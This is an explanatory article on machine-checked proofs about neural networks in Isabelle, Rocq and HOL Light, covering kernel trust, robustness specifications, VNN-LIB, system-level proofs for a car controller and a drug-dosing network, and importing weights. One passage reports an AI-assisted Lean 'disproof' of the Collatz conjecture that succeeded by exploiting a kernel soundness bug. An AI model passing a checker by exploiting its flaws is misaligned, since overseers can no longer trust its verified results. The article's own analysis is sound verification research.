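# Machine-checked proofs about neural networks in Isabelle, Rocq (Coq) and HOL Light: how the automation works and where it fails

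## What a proof assistant checks, and how a neural network appears to it

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language. Users state definitions and theorems, and the program checks every step of every proof. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light are three long-established ones. Mathematicians used HOL Light and Isabelle to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Engineers have used Isabelle to verify the seL4 operating system kernel, Rocq to verify the CompCert C compiler, and HOL Light to verify cryptographic code at Amazon Web Services.

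A trained neural network is a mathematical function, though a very long one to write out. Training has fixed its numbers, and the rest is multiplication, addition and some simple non-linear steps. A user can therefore define the network in a proof assistant and prove theorems about it, for instance that no small change to a given image changes the label the network assigns. How well such a theorem applies to the network in use depends partly on things that no proof assistant checks.

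### A small theorem and its proof

Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *s2n-bignum-bench*, collected 2,284 proof tasks from Amazon's cryptographic library. One of the shortest concerns machine words, which are rows of N bits. In ordinary notation it takes two lines:

> For all N-bit words p and q:
> p OR (NOT q) = NOT ((NOT p) AND q)

The library's own proof in HOL Light is shorter still:

> REPEAT GEN_TAC THEN WORD_BITWISE_TAC

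The names ending in TAC are tactics, commands that reduce a statement to be proved (the goal) to simpler ones or prove it outright. GEN_TAC removes one "for all", so that the goal concerns an arbitrary word p, and REPEAT applies it until none is left. WORD_BITWISE_TAC then proves the equation bit by bit.

A second proof of the same theorem works by rewriting. One known fact turns the NOT of an AND into an OR of NOTs, and another cancels the double NOT on p. Both sides are then p OR (NOT q), and the tactic REFL_TAC completes the proof because anything equals itself. Either proof counts as correct in the benchmark.

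Tactics are ordinary programs, some of them large, and they have bugs. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, keeps those bugs from producing false theorems because it alone can accept a statement as a theorem. This is easiest to see in HOL Light. *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) describes a protected data type for theorems. At the start, the only objects of this type are the axioms, and the only way to make another is to apply one of a short list of primitive rules. The rule REFL takes an expression t and returns the theorem t = t. INST substitutes for variables, so from x + 1 = x + 1 it can make 2 + 1 = 2 + 1. If a user tries to substitute for a compound expression such as 2·n, INST stops with an error, because that step is not valid in general.

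Larger tools also work by applying primitive rules. ARITH_RULE proves a fairly complicated identity between sums of cubes in what looks to the user like one step, but it does this by applying many rules as basic as REFL and INST.

The design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s, and was meant partly to save memory. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) recounts that Robin Milner kept running out of memory, and a protected theorem type removes the need to store proofs. The design also puts tactics outside the kernel. An LCF tactic returns simpler goals and a function that should turn proofs of those goals into a proof of the original one. The function isn't guaranteed to work, and if it fails, the user gets an error message. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes the same behaviour in Isabelle, where bugs in the tools around the kernel cause rejected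 proofs, never false theorems.

This is why an untrusted search tool is safe to use. The kernel checks every proposed proof, whether it comes from a hammer (a tool that sends the goal to external provers), a language model or a guess, so a bad search tool can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

A user learns very little from a failed search. HOL Light's tool for propositional logic, TAUT, fails on the false statement "if p or q, then p and q". It also fails on a true statement about whole numbers, "if 0 < x and x < 7, then 1 ≤ x and x ≤ 6", because it treats the four inequalities as unrelated symbols. ARITH_RULE proves the second statement immediately. Likewise, when a proof about a network fails, the property may be false or the tool may be the wrong one.

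All of this assumes that the kernel is correct. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines of code, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), so a careful person can read all of it. Rocq's kernel has a more complicated job, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) notes critical bugs in it, particularly in the check that recursive definitions are well-founded. The Rocq Prover release notes for version 9.1, from September 2025, list several more repairs to that check. Each repair prevents a way of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A contributor to the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* adds that tactics may be buggy only if they do not corrupt the program's memory, and a Rocq user is able to corrupt it.

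An ordinary user is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a powerful search tool might, because it will try things that no person would. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, another proof assistant. It exploited a kernel bug, which the developers fixed an hour after receiving a minimal example, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

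### Where the three systems differ

Isabelle is a general framework, and nearly everyone uses the version called Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light are built on similar forms of higher-order logic, which is predicate logic with types, in which "for all" can range over functions and sets as well as numbers. Higher-order logic can express most of what anyone would want to prove about a network.

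Rocq, renamed from Coq with version 9.0.0 in March 2025 according to Rocq Prover's *Releases* page, has a richer type system with dependent types, which can mention values. "Vector of 784 real numbers" can then be a type, so before any proving starts, Rocq rejects a definition that feeds such a vector into a layer built for 10 numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counts the lack of dependent types as a limitation of one specification language for networks for this reason. In higher-order logic, the user often has to state that the sizes match as a separate hypothesis and carry it along. HOL Light partly works around this by using a type in place of a number, as with the N in "N-bit words" above.

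When a proof is finished, HOL Light and Isabelle normally keep the theorem and discard the steps. In Rocq, tactics build a proof term, an object whose type is the theorem, and the kernel is a type checker that verifies that the term has this type. According to the Rocq Prover manual, users can therefore install elaborate plugins without worrying about bugs in them. An auditor can also recheck a stored proof term with a separate program.

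Proofs about neural networks also need a lot of calculation. Rocq's kernel can evaluate expressions while checking a proof, though *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* calls it rather slow at this. Isabelle/HOL can export expressions as a program, run it and bring the results back as theorems. The Kepler project used this feature, but using it means trusting the export and the program's execution as well as the kernel. HOL Light's standard tools use the primitive rules even for arithmetic.

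### A network as a formula

In a feedforward network the input passes through a series of layers, with no loops. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. An activation function then acts on every entry of the result, usually in all layers except the last. With σ for the activation function and L layers, the network is the composition

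f = A_L ∘ σ ∘ A_{L−1} ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ A_1, where A_i(x) = W_i x + b_i.

A common choice of σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(x, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(2x₁ − x₂, 0)
h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

Let h₁ be the score for class A and h₂ the score for class B. The class with the higher score is the network's answer. The last affine map passes both scores on unchanged. For the input (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 0, so the answer is A.

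In a proof assistant, the entire network is a definition containing the weights 2, −1, −1 and 1. A real network has thousands or billions of weights, but its definition is of the same kind. The definition includes nothing about the training data or what A and B stand for.

The property that people most often prove about such a definition is local robustness: no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the classification. Write x̂ for the given input, c for its class, f_j for the score of class j and ε for the distance. Then local robustness at x̂ is the formula

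∀x. ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

The bars denote distance, often measured as the largest change in any single coordinate. A proof is useful because the "for all" covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite test set can do.

With x̂ = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, both inputs to the small network lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The quantity 2x₁ − x₂ is then at least 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU's input, x₂ − x₁, can be positive or negative, so the proof splits into two cases. If x₂ ≤ x₁, the score for B is zero and A scores higher. If x₂ > x₁, A's score exceeds B's by (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, which is at least 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5. The network is therefore robust at ε = 0.1. It is not robust at ε = 0.25, because the input (0.75, 1.25) scores 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B.

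A proof assistant can carry out this same argument. Once the proof has split each max into its two cases, only linear inequalities remain, and all three systems have tactics for those. The number of cases is the problem, because it doubles with every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. Forty such ReLUs give about a trillion cases.

Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness a little differently, as a bound δ on how far the output can move, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. In the example with ε = 0.1, neither score moves by more than 0.3, which is less than half of A's lead at (1, 1), so the class can't change. Keeping each score's change below half of the lead is sufficient to preserve the class, but not necessary. At ε = 0.18, the first score can move by 0.54, more than half of the lead, yet A still has the higher score for every allowed input.

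Specialised programs called neural-network verifiers, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, also handle questions of this form. The user supplies a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and the verifier tries to decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, either by finding a counterexample or by establishing that none exists. For local robustness, P is "x lies within ε of x̂" and Q is "class c has the highest score". Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and a proof assistant working alone is a poor substitute for them on this kind of question. But when a verifier returns only "yes", the user has to trust a complicated program, because no kernel has checked the answer. The standard query language can also only express conditions on the inputs and outputs of one network at a time, whereas a proof assistant can state theorems about two networks at once, about every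 network of a certain form, or about a vehicle controlled by a network.

### What a theorem about a network leaves open

A machine-checked theorem about a neural network has the form "model M satisfies property S". M is the definition of the network in the logic, S is a formula, and the kernel checks that S follows from M and the axioms. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's developers, wrote in a mailing-list discussion that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many pieces spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". Those three problems cover most of what can go wrong with a finished theorem about a network.

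Proving that a network satisfies S doesn't show that S expresses what its users want. Local robustness at (1, 1) guarantees that the answer stays A nearby. If A is the wrong answer at (1, 1), the same theorem guarantees that the network is wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Rao and colleagues treat writing the specification of Amazon's cryptographic code as a task separate from proving it, and human experts had to do both. For cryptographic arithmetic, there is at least a mathematical function to compare the code with, but there is none for a requirement such as "recognises pedestrians".

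M may not match the network that runs. The calculation above used exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks nearly always use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The network may also have been converted to another file format, because verifiers usually read an exchange format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications assume that a guarantee about the converted network extends to the original.

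A proof assistant's kernel is working correctly when it accepts a proof from contradictory assumptions, because anything follows from a contradiction. Harrison and Lee give an example from circuit design. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so if its output is connected to its own input, the logical description of the circuit is "the output is true exactly when it is false". From this, HOL Light proves that the moon is made of cheese. A mistyped input range can also make the hypotheses of a network proof contradictory. If they require x₁ ≥ 0.9 and x₁ ≤ 0.8, every network satisfies the theorem.

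The trusted base of a theorem is everything that must be correct for the theorem to be true of the real system. Most of the CompCert compiler is written in Rocq, but the compiler runs outside Rocq, so its trusted base includes both the kernel and whatever turns the Rocq text into a working program. For the two-neuron network, the trusted base would include the kernel and the computer it ran on, the definition of max, the four weights as copied from the trained network, the rounding in the deployed code, and whatever turns a sensor reading into x₁ and x₂.

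## Choosing the property and deriving it from what the system must do

Proving something about a network requires choosing a formula to prove, and most networks have no obvious one. Programmers usually want a program to terminate and never deadlock, and both properties have standard definitions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that for a network, it may be unclear what correctness means. Formulas that concern only the network's inputs and outputs are easy to write down. Deriving a formula from the needs of a larger system, such as a car, takes more work but can lead to a theorem that someone wants.

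### Properties of the network alone

The simplest property is an output bound: whenever the input lies in a given box, the output lies between two given numbers. Local robustness, defined above, keeps the classification fixed near one input. Monotonicity means that raising one input while holding the rest fixed never lowers the output. A lender might want this of a credit score and an applicant's income. A Lipschitz bound K limits how fast the output can change anywhere:

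‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

In the two-neuron network above, the score for A is max(2x₁ − x₂, 0). It never falls when x₁ rises, so it is monotone in x₁. If neither input changes by more than ε, then 2x₁ − x₂ changes by at most 3ε, and replacing negative values with zero can't widen a difference. So K = 3 for this score, and by the same reasoning K = 2 for B's score. The gap between the scores can shrink by at most 5ε. At (1, 1), A leads by 1, so it stays ahead for every ε below 0.2. This is the exact limit here, but a Lipschitz bound usually gives a limit below the exact one.

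A constant network, which ignores its input, can satisfy all of these properties because its output stays within bounds, never falls and never changes. Proving them therefore doesn't show that a network performs its task well.

Local robustness can at least be stated in terms of real examples. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a chapter in the tutorial for the Vehicle language, states it for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The formula includes two details that are easy to leave out. The altered image must still be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The required label also comes from the data set rather than from the network's output, so a network that misclassifies the original image fails immediately.

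A proof of this kind covers only a small neighbourhood of each chosen image. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that the regions verifiers could prove robust were too small to reach the test-set images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the fact that designers care about all the relevant neighbourhoods, not a single one. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the use of neighbourhoods as specifications "extremely overfitted".

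Geng and colleagues propose describing a class in terms of which neurons are on or off when the network processes members of that class. Their patterns matched 84% of the MNIST data while covering much larger regions. But the patterns come from the trained network, so if the network has learnt the wrong thing, the patterns will include that mistake.

### When a counterexample is not an error

A verifier refutes local robustness by producing a counterexample, an image within ε of the original that the network labels differently. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined whether a person would call such cases mistakes. In one of their examples, the original is a handwritten 0, and the counterexample, which the network labels 6, looks like a 6. They call this a false positive because the network violates the formula but gives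 a label that an expert would accept for the altered image.

Judging thousands of images by eye is slow, so they used votes from other networks instead. For MNIST they used nine classifiers and accepted any label that at least three predicted. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used thirteen classifiers and a threshold of four. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six networks and reported false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. Each rate matches the counts for a single network, but pooling the counts for all six gives 5.7% and 3.4%.

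They also checked the vote by hand for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03. It was wrong for 57 of the 695 counterexamples, and in 44 of those cases it had treated a harmless image as a real error. The corrected total is 79 false positives, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property so that a counterexample must receive a label that the voting networks reject for the original image. False positives for the same network fell to 22 out of 682, or 3.2%. They conclude that ordinary local robustness is too strict and keeps verifiers from approving networks that an expert would trust. Their counts support only a mild version of this, since the verifier proved 307 of the 993 images robust, up from 294. Most of the images with a harmless counterexample seem to have had a real error nearby as well. The new property also depends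 on nine other networks, so anyone relying on the theorem has to trust their votes.

### What a property file means

Even a well-chosen property can become ambiguous in the file the user gives to a verifier. Many verifiers read VNN-LIB, a standard text format for conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. The network is in a separate ONNX file.

A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property. To prove that output 0 is greater than output 1 for every input in a box, the user writes a file containing the box and the condition Y0 ≤ Y1. The verifier then searches for an input in the box that satisfies the condition. If there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the property holds.

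*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists what version 1.0 left undefined. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It had no types, so a user couldn't specify whether numbers were real or 32-bit floating-point. It also had no formal semantics, which would turn each file into a definite mathematical question, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered correctly.

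Version 1.0 allows only one network at a time, which is awkward for monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds because they compare two runs of the same network. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The verifier then could not reuse its findings about one copy for the other, and the file it checked was not the deployed file.

In version 2.0, a file can declare the same network twice. For a network with two inputs, the query for monotonicity in the first input looks like this in outline:

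> network f: input A, output B
> network g, equal to f: input C, output D
> A[0] ≤ C[0], A[1] = C[1], B[0] > D[0]

If no A and C satisfy the last line, raising the first input never lowers the output. A similar declaration handles two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Every variable in version 2.0 has a type. A user who chooses the type "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network that runs. Many verifiers already ignore rounding, but version 1.0 files did not record that the user had agreed to it.

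The semantics was harder to define, because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it has announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what a model format has to supply, including its number types and the function that each model computes. A VNN-LIB file has an exact meaning only once somebody supplies that list, which still has to be done for ONNX. Roy and colleagues checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, another proof assistant with dependent types, and expected the new format to feature in the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers.

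### Working back from the system

A well-defined file can still contain a property that nobody needs. Passengers want their car to stay on the road, and Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* points out that this depends on the car, the road and the physics as well as the network.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe a way to derive what the network must do from what the system must do. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical world. The system property is Φ. The user looks for a network property ψ that makes both halves of this formula true:

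ψ(N) ∧ (∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))))

The left half is about one trained network, and a neural-network verifier can prove it. The right half is about every function f that satisfies ψ, so it contains no weights. A person can prove it in a proof assistant by the usual methods for physics and software. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))). After retraining, only the left half needs a new proof.

Some automatic tools analyse the network and its surroundings together by computing which states the system can reach. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps. A proof assistant can instead use induction to prove a property for every future step.

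An earlier project by Teuber and colleagues used the same decomposition but joined the two halves on paper. Daggitt and colleagues join them with Vehicle. The user writes ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and definitions for Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or the industrial proof assistant Imandra. The proof assistant takes the verifier's result as an assumption.

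The user has to find a ψ that is strong enough to imply Φ, yet simple enough for a verifier to handle and a network to learn. The method also needs a Φ to start from. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) say in *Vehicle* that the method does not easily apply to vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. The same difficulty arises for properties such as honesty.

### A car in a crosswind

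The example comes from Boyer, Green and Moore, who verified a hand-written controller in 1990. In Imandra's version of their theorem, a vehicle that starts at (0, 0, 0) never strays more than 3 units from its line. Daggitt and colleagues replace the controller with a neural network and prove the corresponding theorem in all four proof assistants.

The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it while its sideways position p is between −3 and 3. The state also includes the wind speed w, the car's sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. Each step updates them as follows:

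w′ = w + d, where the wind shift d is at most 1 in either direction
p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is at most 0.25 in either direction
v′ = v + f(s′, s)

The function f is the network. Its inputs are the current and previous readings, and its output is a change in velocity. Everything starts at zero. The network property ψ is:

if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

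The expression 2x₀ − x₁ equals x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), which is where the next reading would be if the car moved as far again as it did in the last step. So ψ means the network must cancel this predicted position with an error below 1.25.

To see why this is enough, write r for the network's error, f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s. The position one step later is

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″.

By the definition of r, the new velocity v′ is v + r − 2s′ + s. The earlier position update gives v = p′ − p − w′. Substituting both,

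p″ = 2p′ − p + (w″ − w′) + r − 2s′ + s.

Each reading is a position plus an error, so s′ = p′ + e′ and s = p + e. The positions cancel, leaving

p″ = (w″ − w′) + r − 2e′ + e.

The wind shift contributes at most 1, the network's error less than 1.25, and the two sensor errors at most 0.5 and 0.25. The total is below 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is off by at most 0.25, so it stays within 3.25 and ψ applies again at the next step. The induction starts with a first reading of 0 and a second of at most 1.25 in size. The car therefore stays on the road for any number of steps.

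The derivation also lets a designer calculate the limit on the network's error before training. The limit of 1.25 is half the road's width, minus 1 for the wind, minus three times the sensor error. With a sensor error of 0.5, the network's error would have to stay below 0.5, and a sensor error of two thirds would leave no room for network error.

ψ is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A counterexample to ψ is a pair of readings for which this argument fails, and the car might still stay on the road. That is much like the harmless counterexamples in Afzal and colleagues' study.

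The theorem also applies only to the model. The final formula for p″ contains the change in wind speed but not the wind speed itself. If the wind rises by 1 at every step, its speed after a thousand steps is 1,000, and the car stays on the road because the model lets it move sideways at about 1,000 in the other direction, which no real car could do. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the example a toy, and note that a real controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles.

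ψ is written in metres, but the network takes inputs between 0 and 1, so the software first converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8. Vehicle makes the same conversion when it writes the queries for Marabou. In one query, both inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and ψ is violated if 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. An engineer can compare 3.25 metres with the width of a road, but would struggle to notice a mistake in these numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this difference between physical units and network inputs the embedding gap, and it is their main reason for letting users write ψ in units like metres.

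Automatic translation can introduce mistakes. In the Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print for the car, the conversion reads x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8, so a reading of 4 becomes 4.5 instead of 1. The assumption in Rocq is therefore about inputs that Marabou did not check. The induction can still succeed, because it works for any f with property ψ. The Agda file has the brackets. Evaluating the conversion at a single reading is enough to find the error.

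### A drug-dosing device

The car moves in discrete steps, which is a simplification. In their other case study, Daggitt and colleagues model the continuously changing concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin in a patient's blood. The network receives the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

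They use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume of blood V. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

to the concentration. Here k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and k_e the rate at which it eliminates it. The contribution rises to a peak at time t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then declines. The total concentration is the sum over all doses.

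The sum would be difficult to control if doses could overlap freely. Daggitt and colleagues therefore require the interval between doses to be at least t*. When a dose is due, every earlier dose is then past its peak. The worst that can happen is that the new dose reaches its own peak while the rest stays where it is, which gives ψ:

c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe, for every allowed input x with current concentration c.

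The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Until a new dose is given, the total stays within the limit by the induction hypothesis. After that, the contributions from earlier doses only fall and the contribution from the new dose never exceeds its peak, so ψ guarantees that the total stays within the limit.

In Rocq this took about 1,200 lines and used about 200 items from existing libraries. Part of the work was proving results about derivatives of maxima. The exponentials at t* are typically irrational, so a verifier can't handle them exactly. The Vehicle version of ψ therefore uses decimal bounds such as 0.4149 and 0.415, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between them. The network has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output. Daggitt and colleagues trained it to satisfy the specification, and Marabou confirmed that it does. As far as they know, nobody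 had previously used a general-purpose proof assistant to prove safety over unlimited time for a continuous system with a neural controller.

Much of the argument, though, depends on medical assumptions that no proof supports. Daggitt and colleagues describe the one-compartment model as simplistic. Their theorem works for any positive k_a and k_e that differ, but somebody has to measure these for each patient, and they have to stay constant. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail and k_e drops, the drug stays in the blood longer and t* increases, perhaps beyond the interval between doses. C_safe is a clinical judgement. The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, with no allowance for measurement error like the 0.25 in the car example, and that somebody gives every dose on schedule. The specification covers only patients aged 18 to 89 with weights from 50 to 100.

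### The words and the formal theorem

Daggitt and colleagues' main safety theorem begins "For any neural network N" and concludes that the concentration never reaches a critical value. Read literally, this is false, since some networks always prescribe an enormous dose. The formal theorem in Rocq has a hypothesis that the sentence omits:

for every c with 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe, c + C(network(c), t*) ≤ C_safe.

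This is ψ again, so "any neural network" means any network that satisfies ψ. The formal conclusion also allows the concentration to equal C_safe.

Other differences are easier to miss. The network in the formal theorem takes only the concentration as input, because the other four inputs are fixed in advance. The patient's temperature and white cell count therefore never change during treatment, even though an antibiotic should affect both. The total that stays below C_safe is a sum over the doses the network has given. In the definitions as printed, it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although that drug affects the first dose.

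The exported properties aren't quite ψ either. A violation of "the dose is at least 0" is a dose below 0, which is a strict inequality, and Marabou has limitations with those. The properties in the exported Rocq file therefore require the dose to be strictly positive for every allowed input, and below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. For a patient exactly at C_safe, this contradicts ψ, because any positive dose pushes the total over the limit. The excess is less than 0.00005 on a limit of 30, which hardly matters medically, but a kernel won't accept a proof that ignores it. Daggitt and colleagues mention the modifications and state that the original properties suffice for the theorem. Deriving ψ from the exported properties takes an additional step, such as a rule that doses below 0.001 count as zero.

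The constants also need checking. The verification command in the paper sets k_a to 3.5 and k_e to 4.5, while the exported file has them the other way round. The same dose produces a peak 22% lower with the command's values, so a network that passed with those values could overdose a patient whose constants match the exported file.

### Testing a specification

Most of these faults don't cause any proof to fail, so the user has to check for them separately. The easiest to test for is a premise that no input satisfies, such as the mistyped input range in the previous section. For a VNN-LIB file with that mistake, the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", which is also the answer when a meaningful property holds. To detect the mistake, the user can delete the output condition and run the verifier again. If the input conditions are satisfiable, the verifier should now find an input. In a proof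 assistant, the user can prove that a particular input satisfies the premise, such as two readings of zero in the car example.

The statement "for all f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))" has a premise too, and it is useless if no network satisfies ψ. Daggitt and colleagues built their dosing network to show that this was not the case for the drug example. For the car there is an even simpler one with two ReLU neurons:

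f(x₀, x₁) = max(x₁ − 2x₀, 0) − max(2x₀ − x₁, 0)

This always equals x₁ − 2x₀, so its error is zero.

Checking whether a constant network could satisfy the property is also useful. In the car example, a constant output k would have to satisfy |k + 9.75| < 1.25 for the readings (3.25, −3.25) and |k − 9.75| < 1.25 for (−3.25, 3.25). No k satisfies both, so the output of any network with property ψ must depend on the sensor readings.

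The dosing specification fails this test because a device that never treats the infection can satisfy it. A network that always prescribes a dose of zero meets the specification, and although the exported version requires a positive dose, a constant 0.0005 passes. The theorem about overdoses is still correct, but a hospital would need a second property, such as the concentration reaching a therapeutic level, and satisfying both may be much harder.

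Finally, the user can break a good network on purpose and check that verification fails. Reversing the sign of the car controller's output gives 2x₀ − x₁, and for the readings (3.25, −3.25) this raises the quantity that should be below 1.25 to 19.5. Swapping the two inputs instead also gives 19.5, which tests whether the specification and the network take the readings in the same order. If the verifier still reports success, it is checking the wrong property or the wrong network.

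The system proof can be tested in the same way. Raising the 1.25 in ψ to 1.5 lets the car reach 3.25, which is off the road, so the induction should fail. If it still succeeds, the assumptions may be contradictory, or the formal definition of "on the road" may be wrong.

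## Putting the trained network into the logic

The safety proof for the car contains no weights, but a theorem about a particular trained network needs them, so someone has to convert the training framework's files into a definition in the logic. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) explains that this is awkward because formal verification usually starts from something like source code in a language with a formal semantics, which a trained network lacks. Brucker and Stell therefore wrote their own definition of feedforward networks, with an importer for TensorFlow, and tried it on a network that classifies digits on a dot-matrix display. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) documents the current library in full, which has three ways of representing a network.

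### Graphs, lists and matrices

The first representation is the usual textbook graph. A neuron is a record with an activation function, a bias (its entry in the vector b), an identity number and a learning rate, which has no effect on the output. A connection has a weight, a source and a target. The output is computed recursively. The value on a connection is its weight times the value of its source neuron, which depends on that neuron's incoming connections, and so on back to the inputs. Every connection must run from a lower identity number to a higher one, which makes it easier to prove that the recursion ends.

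Graphs are easy to picture but awkward to calculate with. The incoming values form a set, which can't contain the same number twice, so two connections that each carried 0.5 would add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Brucker and Stell avoid this by pairing each value with the identity number of its neuron. The definition also recomputes a neuron once for every path from it to the output. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, it evaluates every neuron in the first layer 10,000 times per output.

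The other two representations treat the network as a sequence of layers, as TensorFlow does. One stores the weights as lists and the other as matrices. The list version pairs inputs with weights using the function zip, which stops at the end of the shorter list. If a neuron has nine weights and receives eight inputs, zip drops the last weight and the sum still looks plausible. The list version therefore checks the sizes before each layer and returns "no result" if they don't match. The library proves that a well-formed network gives a result exactly when the input has the right length.

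Brucker and Stell recommend lists for verifying a particular network, since Isabelle can evaluate them directly. Matrices are better for general theorems because results from linear algebra apply to them. For example, the library includes a proof of a Lipschitz bound for any dense layer, one that connects every input to every neuron. The bound is the activation function's Lipschitz constant times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A further theorem shows that a sequence of Lipschitz layers has a Lipschitz constant but doesn't give its value. The type this theorem uses for vectors also forces every layer to have the same width, so a network that narrows from nine inputs to three neurons would need padding with zeros.

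The library has functions that convert lists to matrices and back, and two theorems show that the conversion never changes the output of a well-formed network. A user can therefore prove a general result about matrices and apply it to a particular network stored as lists. The theorems hold over any commutative ring, so they cover the real numbers but not floating-point numbers, where rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions.

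The graph version has weaker support. Brucker and Stell also claim that graphs and layers are equivalent, but their theorems relating the two are about structure. One shows that the function for adding a dense layer connects every old neuron to every new one, but not that the weights and outputs are right. A second prediction function for graphs, meant to return several outputs at once, is a stub that always gives an error.

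The activation functions also need definitions. For those that involve exponentials, the library offers polynomial substitutes that are easier to calculate with. The simplest useful one replaces eˣ with 1 + x + x²/2. At an input of 3, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is about 0.95, but with this substitute it is about 0.29. A proof about a network that uses the substitute applies to the trained network only if the user also bounds the difference between the two.

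### From TensorFlow's files to fractions

The importer reads the format of TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, which stores a network in two files. A JSON file describes the layers and lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights. A binary file contains the weights in the same order, with four bytes for each 32-bit number. A layer with two inputs and one output has two weights and a bias, so it takes up 12 bytes in the binary file.

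One weight from the "compass" network, the library's main example, shows what happens to these numbers. The trained value is −5030641/2097152, or about −2.39879656. The importer processes it in five steps:

1. It parses the JSON file to find out which layer the weight belongs to.
2. It reads the four bytes, least significant first, and decodes them into a sign, an exponent and a fraction.
3. It writes the result into the JSON data as the decimal −2.3987966.
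4. It converts the JSON data into a list of layers.
5. It generates an Isabelle definition in which the weight is the fraction −11993983/5000000.

Isabelle calculates with this fraction exactly, but the fraction differs from the trained weight by about 0.00000004 because the decimal in step 3 has only eight digits. No 32-bit number could equal the fraction, since the denominator of such a number in lowest terms is always a power of two. The weight's full value is still recoverable because the JSON file happens to contain a longer copy of it, as the layer's initial setting. An importer could avoid the discrepancy by writing the weight as −5030641/2097152.

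All five steps are ordinary code in ML, the language in which much of Isabelle is written. No theorem guarantees that the finished definition matches the two files on disk, or that the converter produced those files correctly. The kernel checks nothing before it receives the definition, and it would also accept a definition with the wrong weights.

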